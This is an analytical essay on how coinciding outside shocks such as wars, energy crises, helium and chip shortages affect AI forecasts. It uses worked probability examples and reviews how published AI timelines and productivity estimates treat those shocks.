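# Forecasting the effects of AI when several outside shocks arrive at once

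## What is a coinciding shock, and why does it matter whether shocks are linked?

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how quickly AI systems will improve, how widely people will use them, and how this will affect jobs, economic growth and safety. Most of their forecasts describe a world in which little else changes. An outside shock, such as a war, an energy shortage, a break in trade or a financial crisis, could make such a forecast wrong, and several shocks can happen at once. Shocks coincide when they strike within the same period, such as a year, or when one begins before the effects of another have passed.

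When shocks coincide, a forecaster needs to estimate how often they arrive together, which depends on whether they are linked. The forecaster also needs to estimate how much harm they do in combination, which may be more or less than the sum of their separate harms. People often confuse these two estimates because the phrase "interacting crises" covers both.

### Terms

A shock is a sudden, large change in conditions that a forecast's central case did not include. A 2026 report from the US research organization RAND, *A Typology of Economic Shocks and Applications for Macroeconomic Analysis* (Zhang, Giambertoni and colleagues), sorts economic shocks into 20 types. In its definition, a shock typically moves growth in real gross domestic product (GDP), employment or inflation by at least half a percentage point from the baseline. A change in federal revenue or spending worth 0.1% of GDP also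 counts. A forecaster of AI would need a different threshold, for example a 10% fall in the supply of AI chips.

An exogenous shock arises outside the system that the forecaster is studying, so for an AI forecast it is a shock that AI did not cause. An earthquake that stops a chip factory is exogenous, but a stock market crash that starts with disappointing profits at AI companies is not. Whether a shock is exogenous depends on what is being forecast. Zhang and colleagues list the adoption of AI as an example of a productivity shock, which makes sense when forecasting the US economy but would be circular when forecasting AI. Ramey (2016), in *Macroeconomic Shocks and Their Propagation*, a survey of the economics literature, makes the same point about war. An economist can treat the geopolitical event behind a war as exogenous, while a political scientist might explain that event as a response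 to something else. Ramey adds that if rainfall caused the war, the rainfall would be the original shock.

A baseline forecast describes what will happen if no major shock occurs, which can differ from what will probably happen. Suppose ten different shocks could each upset a forecast, and each has a 10% chance of occurring in a given year. If the shocks are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one does not change the chance of another, the probability of a year with none of them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The baseline would therefore fail in most years, even though each shock is unlikely.

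A conditional forecast is a probability or estimate that assumes some stated event happens, such as the chance of a power shortage if a war cuts off gas supplies. A joint probability is the chance that two or more events all happen. The joint probability of a war and a power shortage is the chance of the war multiplied by the chance of a shortage given the war. If each has a 10% chance and they are independent, the joint probability is 1%. If the war raises the chance of a shortage to 20%, the joint probability is 2%.

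### Why shocks arrive together

Shocks may coincide because they share a cause. Zhang and colleagues describe the COVID-19 recession of 2020 as a case where one public health emergency led to a drop in US exports, a loss of consumer confidence, and shipping bottlenecks that raised input prices. One shock may also trigger another, as when falling US house prices brought on a banking crisis before the 2008 crash and the banks then cut their lending. Shocks may also coincide by chance, as when swine flu spread in 2009 while governments were still dealing with failed banks.

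Linked arrival is the tendency of shocks to come together because they share a cause or because one causes another. Unlinked shocks also coincide by chance, so a link is hard to detect from a short record. The kind of link matters too. Suppose that war and power shortages each occur in 10% of years, and both occur in 2%. Shortages then occur in 20% of war years and about 9% of other years. War could be triggering the shortages, but the figures would fit equally well if some underlying tension caused both. The difference doesn't matter to a forecaster who only wants to know what a war implies about power supplies, but it matters to a government that hopes to prevent shortages by preventing war, because peace would lower the risk of a shortage only if war is the trigger.

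Ramey's survey requires shocks to be uncorrelated with one another, because otherwise an economist cannot separate their effects. If a war moves both government spending and interest rates, Ramey counts the event behind the war as the only true shock and the rest as responses to it. Zhang and colleagues object that this approach often leads economists to study shocks in isolation and miss how concurrent ones magnify each other. They disagree largely because their purposes differ. Ramey's rule is sound for measuring what each cause does, but a forecaster who accepts that a war is the single original cause may still need to know how often a power shortage and a credit squeeze will come with it.

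### How much linkage changes the odds

Suppose three shocks (a war that disrupts chip supplies, a power shortage and a financial crisis) each have a 10% chance of occurring in any year. If they are independent, the chance that all three occur in the same year is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that the world is calm in 80% of years and under stress in 20%. In a calm year each shock has a 5% chance, and in a stressed year each has a 30% chance. Within a given year the shocks are still independent. The overall chance of each shock is also unchanged, since 80% of 5% plus 20% of 30% is 10%. A forecaster who examined the shocks one by one would find no difference between the two worlds. The chance of all three is another matter:

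0.8 × 0.05³ + 0.2 × 0.30³ = 0.0001 + 0.0054 = 0.0055, or 0.55%

That is five and a half times the figure for independent shocks, and nearly all of it comes from the stressed years. The full set of outcomes follows.

| Shocks in one year | Independent | Calm and stressed years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.90% | 75.45% |
| Exactly one | 24.30% | 19.65% |
| Exactly two | 2.70% | 4.35% |
| All three | 0.10% | 0.55% |

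When shocks are linked, the chance of at least two in a year rises from 2.8% to 4.9%. The chance of a year with no shock also rises, because the same number of shocks falls in fewer years. The baseline forecast is therefore right slightly more often, but when it is wrong, it is more likely to be badly wrong.

Linking the shocks changes the conditional forecasts but not the individual ones. If the shocks are independent, news of a war leaves the chance of a power shortage at 10%. In the calm-and-stressed world, the same news raises the estimated chance that the year is a stressed one from 20% to 60%, which doubles the chance of a power shortage to 20%. After two shocks, the chance of the third is 27.5%.

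A forecaster could easily overlook this because the correlation between any two of the shocks is only 0.11, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. A forecaster whose records covered only calm years would do worse. In those records the shocks would be unrelated, with a 5% chance each, so the forecaster would put the odds of all three happening together at 1 in 8,000, when the true odds are about 1 in 180.

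A single year with several shocks is only weak evidence that shocks are linked. If they are linked because some years are calm and others stressed, regardless of the year before, a decade contains at least one year with two or more shocks about 39% of the time. If shocks are independent, the figure is 25%. The case for linkage therefore has to rest mainly on knowledge of the mechanism, for example that a particular war would cut off a particular supply of gas.

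### What shocks do in combination

Shocks interact when their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Unrelated shocks can interact strongly, and shocks whose arrivals are closely linked may not interact at all.

In a simple model of compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, a country has enough chips for 100 units of AI capacity, enough electric power for 110 and enough finance for 130. These numbers are again invented. Capacity is the smallest of the three, so it is 100. A 30% cut in power alone would reduce it to 77, a loss of 23 units. A 40% cut in finance alone would reduce it to 78, a loss of 22. If both cuts happened together, capacity would be 77, so the combined loss would be 23, not the 45 a forecaster would get by adding the two losses. The finance cut adds nothing because the power cut already holds capacity below 78.

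The overlap also affects recovery. If the government restores only the power supply, capacity rises from 77 to 78, and if it restores only finance, capacity stays at 77, so almost all of the benefit comes from repairing both. In the model, nobody can substitute one input for another, an assumption that is most plausible over a few months. Over a longer period, a company with money could buy its own generators, so a financial shock would also remove one way of coping with the power shock.

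The opposite case is a system with a backup. Suppose a data center can draw all the power it needs from either of two suppliers. Losing one supplier does no harm, but losing both causes a loss of 100 units out of 100. A forecaster who studied each loss separately would correctly find that neither does harm on its own, but adding the two results would give a forecast of no loss when both fail.

Most real systems contain both arrangements. A data center may be able to run on either its grid connection or its diesel generators, but it also needs chips and money, which electricity can't replace.

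When two shocks are linked so that they coincide more often, the average loss rises if their combined loss is larger than the sum of their separate losses, and falls if it is smaller. To a first approximation, the average yearly loss is each shock's probability times the loss it causes alone, added together. The exact figure also includes a correction, which is the combined loss minus the sum of the separate losses, all multiplied by the probability that both shocks occur. In the table below, each shock has a 10% yearly chance, and the chance of both is 1% if they are independent and 2% in the calm-and-stressed world.

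| Illustration | Loss from each shock alone | Loss from both | Average yearly loss, independent | Average yearly loss, linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses add up | 23 and 22 | 45 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Smallest input sets capacity | 23 and 22 | 23 | 4.28 | 4.06 |
| Either of two suppliers is enough | 0 and 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Where losses add up, linkage doesn't change the average loss, but it doubles the chance of the worst outcome, a loss of 45, from 1% to 2%. Where one scarce input sets the limit, linkage slightly reduces the average loss, because shocks that fall in the same year overlap. Where the system relies on spares, linkage doubles the average loss. In that case, an estimate of how often each supplier fails is of little use without an estimate of how often both fail together.

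### Linkage in extreme events

In the examples so far, a shock either happens or does not. Real shocks vary in size, and large ones may be linked even when small ones are not. Statisticians call this kind of link tail dependence. The "tail" is the far end of a range of outcomes, where rare, very large values lie. *Tail dependence of the Gaussian copula revisited* (Furman, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016) describes tail dependence as the clustering of extreme events.

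Analysts can measure tail dependence by taking the worst 5% of months for electricity supply and finding the share in which chip deliveries also had one of their worst 5% of months. They then repeat the calculation using the worst 1% for both, the worst 0.1% and so on. The two are tail dependent if the share settles above zero rather than shrinking toward it.

Ordinary correlation is a poor guide to whether extreme shocks will arrive together. According to *Transport Gaussian Processes for Regression* (2020), some variables have no correlation and still move together in their extremes, as happens in financial crises and natural disasters. Chip and electricity supplies for AI could plausibly behave this way. Minor delays in chip deliveries and minor dips in power supply have separate, local causes, but the same war could cause a severe shortage of both. Conversely, *Non-linear dependences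 in finance* (2013) notes that two variables can be strongly correlated and yet nearly independent in the extremes. For example, variables that jointly follow the normal distribution (the bell curve) have zero tail dependence at any correlation below 1.

Even with a zero here, joint extremes can be more common than they would be for unrelated variables, as *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* points out. Suppose two normally distributed variables have a correlation of 0.5. When one is in its worst 5%, the other is also in its worst 5% about 24% of the time. At the worst 1% the figure is about 13%, and at the worst 0.1% about 5%. The share is falling toward zero, but 5% is still about fifty times the 0.1% expected if the variables were independent. The danger for a forecaster is assuming that the link fades like this when it actually holds steady in the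 extremes. Critics of the financial models used before the 2008 financial crisis count this error among its main causes.

### The word "polycrisis"

Many writers now use "polycrisis" to mean several crises at once. Tooze (2022), a historian at Columbia University, did much to spread the term with the Financial Times column *Welcome to the world of the polycrisis*. Tooze applied it to shocks of very different kinds that affect one another and are harder to cope with together than the sum of their separate effects. Tooze credits Jean-Claude Juncker, a former president of the European Commission, with bringing the word into use in 2016, and says Juncker took it from Edgar Morin, a French theorist of complexity who had used it since the 1990s. One of the column's examples is the bond market panic that brought down a British government in 2022. Tooze attributes investors' nervousness to the cost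 of energy subsidies and to the Bank of England's plan to reduce its holdings of bonds bought during the pandemic.

Under Tooze's definition, the effects of shocks interact, and the combined harm is always greater than the sum of the separate harms. This is true of the data center with two power suppliers, but not of the country whose capacity depends on its scarcest input, where the combined loss was about half the sum of the separate losses. A forecaster has to work out case by case whether the effects of a given set of shocks compound or overlap.

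Other critics argue that the word "polycrisis" adds nothing. *Earth's polycrisis is no mere illusion*, by Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and Janzwood, quotes two of them. The columnist Gideon Rachman asked whether the word meant anything beyond "lots of bad stuff happening simultaneously and one thing can affect another", and the historian Niall Ferguson called the present troubles "history happening". In *So we're in a polycrisis. Is that even a thing?*, a Bloomberg Opinion column, Kluth argues that humanity's problems have always been linked and recommends simple words.

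Homer-Dixon and colleagues at the Cascade Institute reply that today's crises are more numerous and diverse than those of the 1970s, do far more harm together than they would separately, and increasingly happen at the same time. Their strongest evidence is that individual risks are worsening. They cite a predicted rise in the rate of global warming from 0.18 to 0.27 degrees Celsius per decade and a run of disease outbreaks since 2002. They propose that these risks are linked because warming makes such outbreaks more likely. They don't estimate how much more often crises now coincide, or compare their combined harm with the total harm the crises would do separately.

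Researchers who have studied the term "polycrisis" mostly defend it. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *New study ahead of Davos* (2026) reports on interviews with fifty experts, whose views fell into four distinct perspectives, all of which rejected the claim that the term is merely a buzzword. The researchers still warned that casual use could turn it into a cliché, and they said the confusion arose because it became a policy slogan before scholars took it up.

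Rachman's objection is fair as far as forecasting goes, because the word "polycrisis" doesn't give a joint probability or a combined loss. But the linkage still matters. "One thing can affect another" is a casual description of the linkage that, in the example above, made three simultaneous shocks five and a half times as likely. Some of the more detailed accounts of polycrisis also contain ideas that a forecaster could use. Tooze's *Polycrisis*, a newsletter essay written to accompany the column, reproduces a list of properties by Christopher Hobson and Matthew Davies. One is "cross purposes", meaning that each crisis can get in the way of solving another by competing for attention and resources.

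Definitions of "polycrisis" differ widely. Juncker used the word for Europe's difficulties in the years after 2014. The Cascade Institute's April 2022 definition, which Tooze also quotes, requires at least three interacting systemic risks with the potential to damage humanity's prospects irreversibly. A forecaster estimating the probability of a polycrisis by 2030 would first have to choose one of these definitions, because a year could easily fit Juncker's usage but fall far short of the Cascade Institute's.

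## What do AI forecasts assume about the rest of the world?

Most published AI forecasts are baseline forecasts, although they are not always labeled as such. A forecaster can include a shock as a variable, so that users can see how a cut in chip supply, for example, would change the result. A forecaster can also exclude the shock with a caveat, or fold it into an overall judgment without saying how much it counted, but many do none of these.

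### Capability timelines

A capability timeline gives the date by which AI systems will probably be able to do some stated kind of work. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group that produces some of the most detailed timelines, published a scenario called AI 2027 in April 2025. A companion document, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", meaning AI that can do the coding work of the company's best engineer much faster and more cheaply. According to the caption of its main chart, the forecast assumes no large catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown chosen by governments or companies, and no significant disruption of supply chains.

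The forecasters then gave a second set of dates that allows for influences outside the models, including geopolitics and macroeconomics. Lifland's two models had medians of 2027 and 2028, and the adjusted median was 2030. Jurkovic's median moved from 2027 to 2028, and that of three professional forecasters from 2032 to 2033. These delays of one to three years cover every outside factor at once, including the chance that the models were wrong, so a reader cannot tell how much of the delay is for war or recession. In one of the models, Lifland and Jurkovic added up the time AI would need to overcome several remaining weaknesses, and they assumed that if one proved hard the others probably would too. They made no similar calculation of how outside events might be linked.

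The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, a replacement published in December 2025, treats compute as an input whose growth can slow as developers reach limits on chip production, investment and energy. A user could therefore represent a recession or a chip cut-off by lowering the path of compute. The group itself allowed for gradual slowing, and its new projections of compute and staff at the leading AI project grow more slowly than the old ones. That change alone delayed the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder by about a year. Lifland then moved the median date for full automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for things outside the model, mainly its possible mistakes and a shortage of training data.

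In August 2026 the group acknowledged that it had never settled whether its dates allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes. Its documentation implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had assumed they did not. Since then the group has given dates for the case where AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

The latest forecasts give much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) relied most on a report from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a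 speedup that large by November at under 4%.

The forecasters all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The only condition stated for the 2027 date is that there is no substantial deliberate slowdown of AI. None of the methods behind the date includes a chance of war. Some extrapolate AI's recent pace, and one takes the group's existing model and keeps only the runs that match METR's estimate. The date therefore doesn't account for a war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories, even though such a war wouldn't be a deliberate slowdown and so wouldn't violate the stated condition.

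War does appear in the group's work, but as something that AI may cause rather than as an outside shock. In the tabletop exercises based on AI 2027, where players act out how events might unfold, Taiwan is sometimes invaded and a few games end in a third world war. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticizes this approach, arguing that China could well move against Taiwan for other reasons, before either government takes advanced AI seriously. The post accepts that a model may leave such shocks out, but argues that forecasters should say so and estimate how likely the shocks are. Some scenarios do include an outside shock. In *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, a trade war does severe economic damage, the leading company's purchase of new data centers falls through, and many smaller AI companies collapse.

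### Compute and growth models

Other forecasters start from the economics of compute. GATE, a model from the research institute Epoch AI, begins with an estimate, based on the computing power of the human brain, of how much compute it would take to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can. As the AI Futures Project describes it, GATE divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimates how much compute must grow for AI to go from doing 20% of them to doing all of them. Automation speeds up research, which makes software more efficient. Multiplying that efficiency by the compute used in training gives "effective compute", which determines what AI can do. At its median settings, GATE forecasts AGI in 2034.

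GATE does not generate recessions or wars, though a user could study a recession by choosing settings that weaken investment. Epoch AI covers such events separately. In its analysis of the war in Iran, it reports that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz greatly raised electricity costs in much of Europe and Asia, but not in the United States, and that chip factories and some data centers in the affected regions depend on that power. To estimate how the war affects the 2034 date, a reader would have to combine the two pieces of work.

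In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh treat work as a collection of tasks that differ in complexity, with machines taking over increasingly complex ones. Machines can do every task within 20 years in one scenario and within 5 in another. Korinek and Suh assume these timelines to show what would follow for output and wages, and they do not say how likely each is. The scenarios differ mainly in the speed of automation, and none includes a crisis.

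Their model nonetheless shows why a shock might do more than delay the result. Wages in the model depend on whether capital, such as machines and buildings, accumulates fast enough to keep up with automation. If it doesn't, too many workers compete for the remaining tasks and wages fall, which can happen before machines can do everything. A financial crisis that cut investment across the economy while AI continued to improve would therefore make a fall in wages more likely.

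### Productivity estimates

Economists who estimate AI's effect on productivity usually hold the rest of the economy fixed, and often AI's abilities too. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the best-known cautious estimate, multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will change by the average saving on each. Acemoglu estimates that about 20% of tasks are exposed to AI and that companies could profitably automate about 23% of those within ten years, or about 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments had found average labor cost savings of 27%, equal to about 14.4% of a task's total cost. The result is 0.046 × 0.144, or a gain of 0.66% in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labor and capital) over a decade.

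Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the same method in 2024 with their own reading of the evidence. Their median was 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times as much, with a range from 0.07 to 1.24. The two estimates differ only in how many tasks they assume AI will change and how much they assume it will save on each. Neither accounts for war or recession.

Leaving out outside shocks matters less for Acemoglu's estimate than for a timeline, because the estimate is the difference between an economy with AI and the same economy without it. A recession that lowered output equally in both would not change that difference, but a shock that altered AI adoption would. Acemoglu judges that 23% of the tasks exposed to AI would be profitable to automate, and that share depends on the price of compute. If a chip shortage cut the share to 15%, a hypothetical figure, the ten-year gain would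 fall from 0.66% to 0.43%.

### Expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks specialists, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast AI outcomes, such as the share of work tasks that people will do with AI's help by a given date. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events.

These forecasts are unconditional, so in principle they account for every outside shock. If an invasion of Taiwan had stopped progress in 2026, a panel member's forecast for the end of that year would have been wrong, so each member has a reason to allow for the risk. But each published answer is a single number, which can hide different assumptions. Two members could both forecast a score of 50%, one expecting slow progress in a calm world and the other expecting fast progress with some chance of a war. If war broke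 out, the second forecast would need a large revision, and the panel's average would not show this. LEAP would have to ask for conditional forecasts to separate the two.

### Why forecasters leave shocks out

One reason AI forecasts leave out wars is that including them would make the models harder to build. A model of AI progress already has many uncertain settings, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its own are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Adding wars would mean guessing their probability, timing and effect on chips. A forecaster who knows AI well may know little about China's military plans, so it is reasonable to assume peace when forecasting AI and let others forecast war. But someone then has to make the war forecast and combine the two.

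Another reason is that each shock is unlikely in any one year. This reason is weaker than it sounds, because the chances add up over the several years and kinds of shock that a forecast covers. When *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* was written, Manifold, a play-money prediction market, put the chance of an invasion of Taiwan at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. Its author thought the first figure a bit high. Together, the figures imply a chance of roughly 10% a year in 2028 and 2029 if there has been no invasion by then.

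In an invented example, a forecaster gives AI a 60% chance of reaching some milestone within three years if there is no major shock, and a 20% chance if there is at least one. If only one kind of shock is possible, with a 10% chance each year, the chance of three years without it is 73%, and the overall chance of reaching the milestone is 49%. With three independent kinds, each with the same 10% annual chance, the chance of three years without any shock falls to 39%, and the overall chance of reaching the milestone falls to 35%. If the three are linked as in the calm-and-stressed world described earlier, those chances are 43% and 37%. A forecast that ignores shocks is therefore too high by about 11 percentage points when there is one kind, and by more than 20 when there are three.

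The length of the forecast matters as much as the number of shocks. The Taiwan post concedes that when many people expected a rapid AI takeoff in about 2027, they could reasonably treat an unrelated war before then as unlikely. The November 2026 forecasts have returned to that date. If they are right, shocks have little time to interfere with the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, but many years to change how AI affects jobs and growth.

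A more substantial argument from forecasters is that AI's own trend is so strong that outside events hardly matter. In December 2025, Lifland's median date for full automation of coding was mid-2032. Eleven months later, Lifland and the other forecasters expected something more advanced, the Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027. New evidence about AI moved the forecast by more than four years. By comparison, the Taiwan post cites an estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading-edge chips. If losing Taiwan would cause only that much delay, misjudging AI's pace is the bigger danger. But the post also cites a much worse estimate, in which global production of microprocessors falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The forecasters' argument therefore depends partly on which estimate is closer to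 the truth.

This assumption has some historical support. Economists at the IMF found in 2025 that the US sectors most closely related to AI, such as data processing and computer systems design, kept growing through both the 2008–09 crisis and the pandemic recession of 2020. But neither recession cut off the supply of chips for years, and those sectors did not then depend on building AI data centers at today's scale. In most of the AI Futures Project's simulations, most progress toward AGI comes from better software, which needs no new factories. But researchers improve software by running experiments, and the compute for those experiments is a bottleneck in the same model.

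The argument also depends on what is being forecast. A recession may well matter more than AI's trend in a forecast of jobs but less in a forecast of test scores. For productivity growth, the comparison depends on the estimate of AI's effect. Acemoglu estimates that AI adds less than 0.07 percentage points a year, so a shock that just reached RAND's threshold of half a percentage point would be much larger in the year it struck. Aghion and Bunel's median estimate is about the same size as that shock.

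### What 18 months of results show

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) is the best recent test of the argument. In October, it compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the LEAP panel, had expected faster progress than most people. The table shows forecasts that had come due or that events had already overtaken, and one about the economy.

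| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
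| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | Over 1,000 AI researchers: median of about 2054 | September 2026 |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitics, underestimated AI progress most, along with the public. AI experts came closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that reading the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. Superforecasters were also among the least accurate on AI in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. A forecast that covers both AI and outside shocks may therefore need different people's estimates for each.

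The direction of these errors supports the view that AI's own pace mattered more than shocks. Forecasters who ignore wars and recessions should, if anything, expect too much progress. These forecasters expected too little, so leaving out harmful shocks cannot explain their mistakes. Todd's explanation involves only AI, which had been improving faster since 2024. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether that would last, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the faster pace continued. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

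Even the aggressive scenarios erred mainly in their predictions about AI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first estimated that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% of the pace in the scenario, then raised the estimate to about 75% in July. But AI 2027's revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

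Todd's results are much weaker evidence about how much ignoring shocks harms forecasts in general, because 18 months is too short to observe rare events. If a severe chip cut-off has a 10% chance each year, the chance of seeing none in 18 months is 85%. If the yearly chance is only 2%, it is 97%. Seeing no cut-off in 18 months is therefore nearly as likely at the higher risk as at the lower one, so it should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk. The war in Iran did fall within the period, but it was only a mild shock to the leading American companies because US natural gas prices stayed stable.

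The seven results in the table are also not fully independent. The same few AI models produced the scores in mathematics and programming, and better models helped bring in the revenue. Much of the list reflects one surprise, that the faster trend continued. Todd also chose which forecasts to compare, and two of them are Todd's own, made on the LEAP panel and, Todd says, in a rush.

Nearly all the surprises concern AI's capabilities and revenue. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect so soon on GDP and employment, where a recession or an energy shortage would show up first. None of the forecasts in the table concerns accidents, misuse or other harm from AI, so we cannot tell from the scoring whether people who forecast such harm can safely ignore the rest of the world.

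## How do outside shocks reach AI development?

An outside shock can reach AI companies through chips, energy, finance or politics. Each route has its own delay and its own buffers, such as stockpiles and spare suppliers. The harm also depends on the stage of AI development. A trained model is a file of numbers, so a shock can make it more expensive to run, or force a company to ration it, but cannot make it less capable. The next training run will mostly use chips already in data centers. Data centers due in two or three years are the most exposed, because they depend on factories, power lines and loans that companies are still arranging.

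The stock of existing chips protects the first two stages. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, Nvidia's 2023 chip. Only 12 to 16 million of these were operating, because a chip takes one or two quarters to go from sale to use. If all sales had stopped then, installing the chips already sold would still have raised the operating stock by 25% to 67%. The five AI developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total, so they could also have rented more. They could have kept training new models on the compute they had, but the rapid growth in compute behind recent progress would have ended.

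### Chips

A chip shortage today often reflects investment decisions made years earlier, because a new factory takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that chips overtook electric power in 2026 as the tightest limit on new AI compute. TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips.

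CNAS traces part of the chip shortage to the pandemic. In 2020, makers of cars and electronics canceled their chip orders. When demand returned, they double-ordered to be sure of getting enough, and chipmakers built too much capacity and lost money. TSMC and the main memory makers then spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, as demand for AI chips was taking off. If this account is right, a shock in 2020 was still holding back AI companies six years later, through a chain of events that probably no 2020 forecast of AI compute included.

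Memory has been the worst bottleneck for the rest of the electronics industry. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which uses three to four times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so making more of it reduces the supply for phones and computers. Some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025. In a forecast Android Authority reported in December 2026, the market researcher IDC says supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity, and expects phone and PC shipments to fall about 14% this year.

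Demand from AI is the main cause of the memory shortage, so the shortage is not an outside shock in a forecast of AI. It still shows how a shortage can fall on other buyers first. AI companies could outbid phone makers, so for a time phone buyers absorbed the shortage for them. That protection is shrinking now that AI accounts for most of the demand for the main type of working memory. So far, AI companies have faced higher prices and rationing. Epoch AI estimates that the hourly price of AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. According to CNAS, Anthropic tightened its usage limits at peak hours, and Meta extended the planned life of some older data centers because it could not get enough new servers.

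Helium is a better test of an outside shock. Chipmakers use it to cool chips during production. Qatar supplied about 30% of the world's helium until Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz after the US and Israeli strikes of February 28, 2026. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reports that there is no affordable substitute, and that neon might cost 10,000 times as much. Taiwan's chipmakers were badly placed because they bought nearly 88% of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, 2026).

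No fall in chip production has appeared, though someone who knew only these facts would probably have predicted one. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on TSMC's October earnings call, gives third-quarter revenue of $46.7 billion, 16% more than in the previous quarter and above the company's own forecast. Revenue also rises with prices, so it is only a rough guide to the number of chips delivered. A chemist whom Marketplace interviewed in November had not heard of any company shutting a plant. The South Korean memory maker SK Hynix said early in the war that it had enough stock and a variety of suppliers. The clearest sign of strain in Marketplace's account is at Polar Semiconductor, a small American manufacturer, where one of three suppliers has restricted deliveries.

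Asian chipmakers coped partly by buying helium from the United States. Wang (2026), in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*, warns that this replaces one dependence with another. In July, ABC News' *China blocks exports of helium, key for chipmaking* (2026) reported that China had temporarily stopped its helium exports because the war was squeezing supply. In this case of linked arrival, one shock triggered another, as the war led a country that was not fighting to restrict trade.

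Export controls can act faster than a shortage of materials, because they stop finished chips. They have a smaller effect on the total supply of AI compute, since factory capacity that one buyer loses goes to another. In March 2026, when uncertainty over US rules stalled sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, Nvidia moved the factory capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips, which American companies had already ordered. China can also restrict supplies. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets and some chipmaking equipment. It suspended them the following month, too soon to test how long chipmakers' stocks would last.

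### Energy

A fuel shock can raise the cost of running data centers, raise the cost of making chips, or delay the power supply for new sites. The war on Iran allows a partial test of the first two. Strategic Energy Map's *Energy infrastructure events* (2026), a running log of the conflict, records that the closure of Hormuz cut off most of the Gulf's exports of oil and liquefied natural gas (LNG), and that strikes removed about 17% of Qatar's LNG capacity for three to five years. Oil returned to its pre-war price after a truce in June, but the truce collapsed in July. Munroe and Mukherjee (2026) reported in *Brent crude rises above $100 a barrel as Middle East conflict intensifies* that the benchmark price was above $100 a barrel again by September 9.

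The oil price has stayed high since then. Brent crude stood at $96.30 on December 2, according to Ship & Bunker's *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact* (2026). Mines were still damaging tankers, but shipping from the Gulf had largely recovered, and analysts at the bank ING expected an oil surplus in 2027.

Taiwan looked like the weak point early in the Iran war, when Wccftech, a technology news site, relayed a report that the island held only about 11 days' supply of liquefied natural gas and that TSMC used more than 10% of the island's electricity. Bloomberg's *Iran War Chokepoints Begin to Cast Doubt on Global Chip Supply* (2026) reported similar worries in mid-March, although TSMC and Taiwanese officials were reassuring. Invezz's *After Hormuz, is Taiwan the next economic shock* (2026) listed the buffers as three months of oil, idle coal plants being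 restarted, and helium from American suppliers. It expected chip companies to get through the summer by paying more and passing on the cost.

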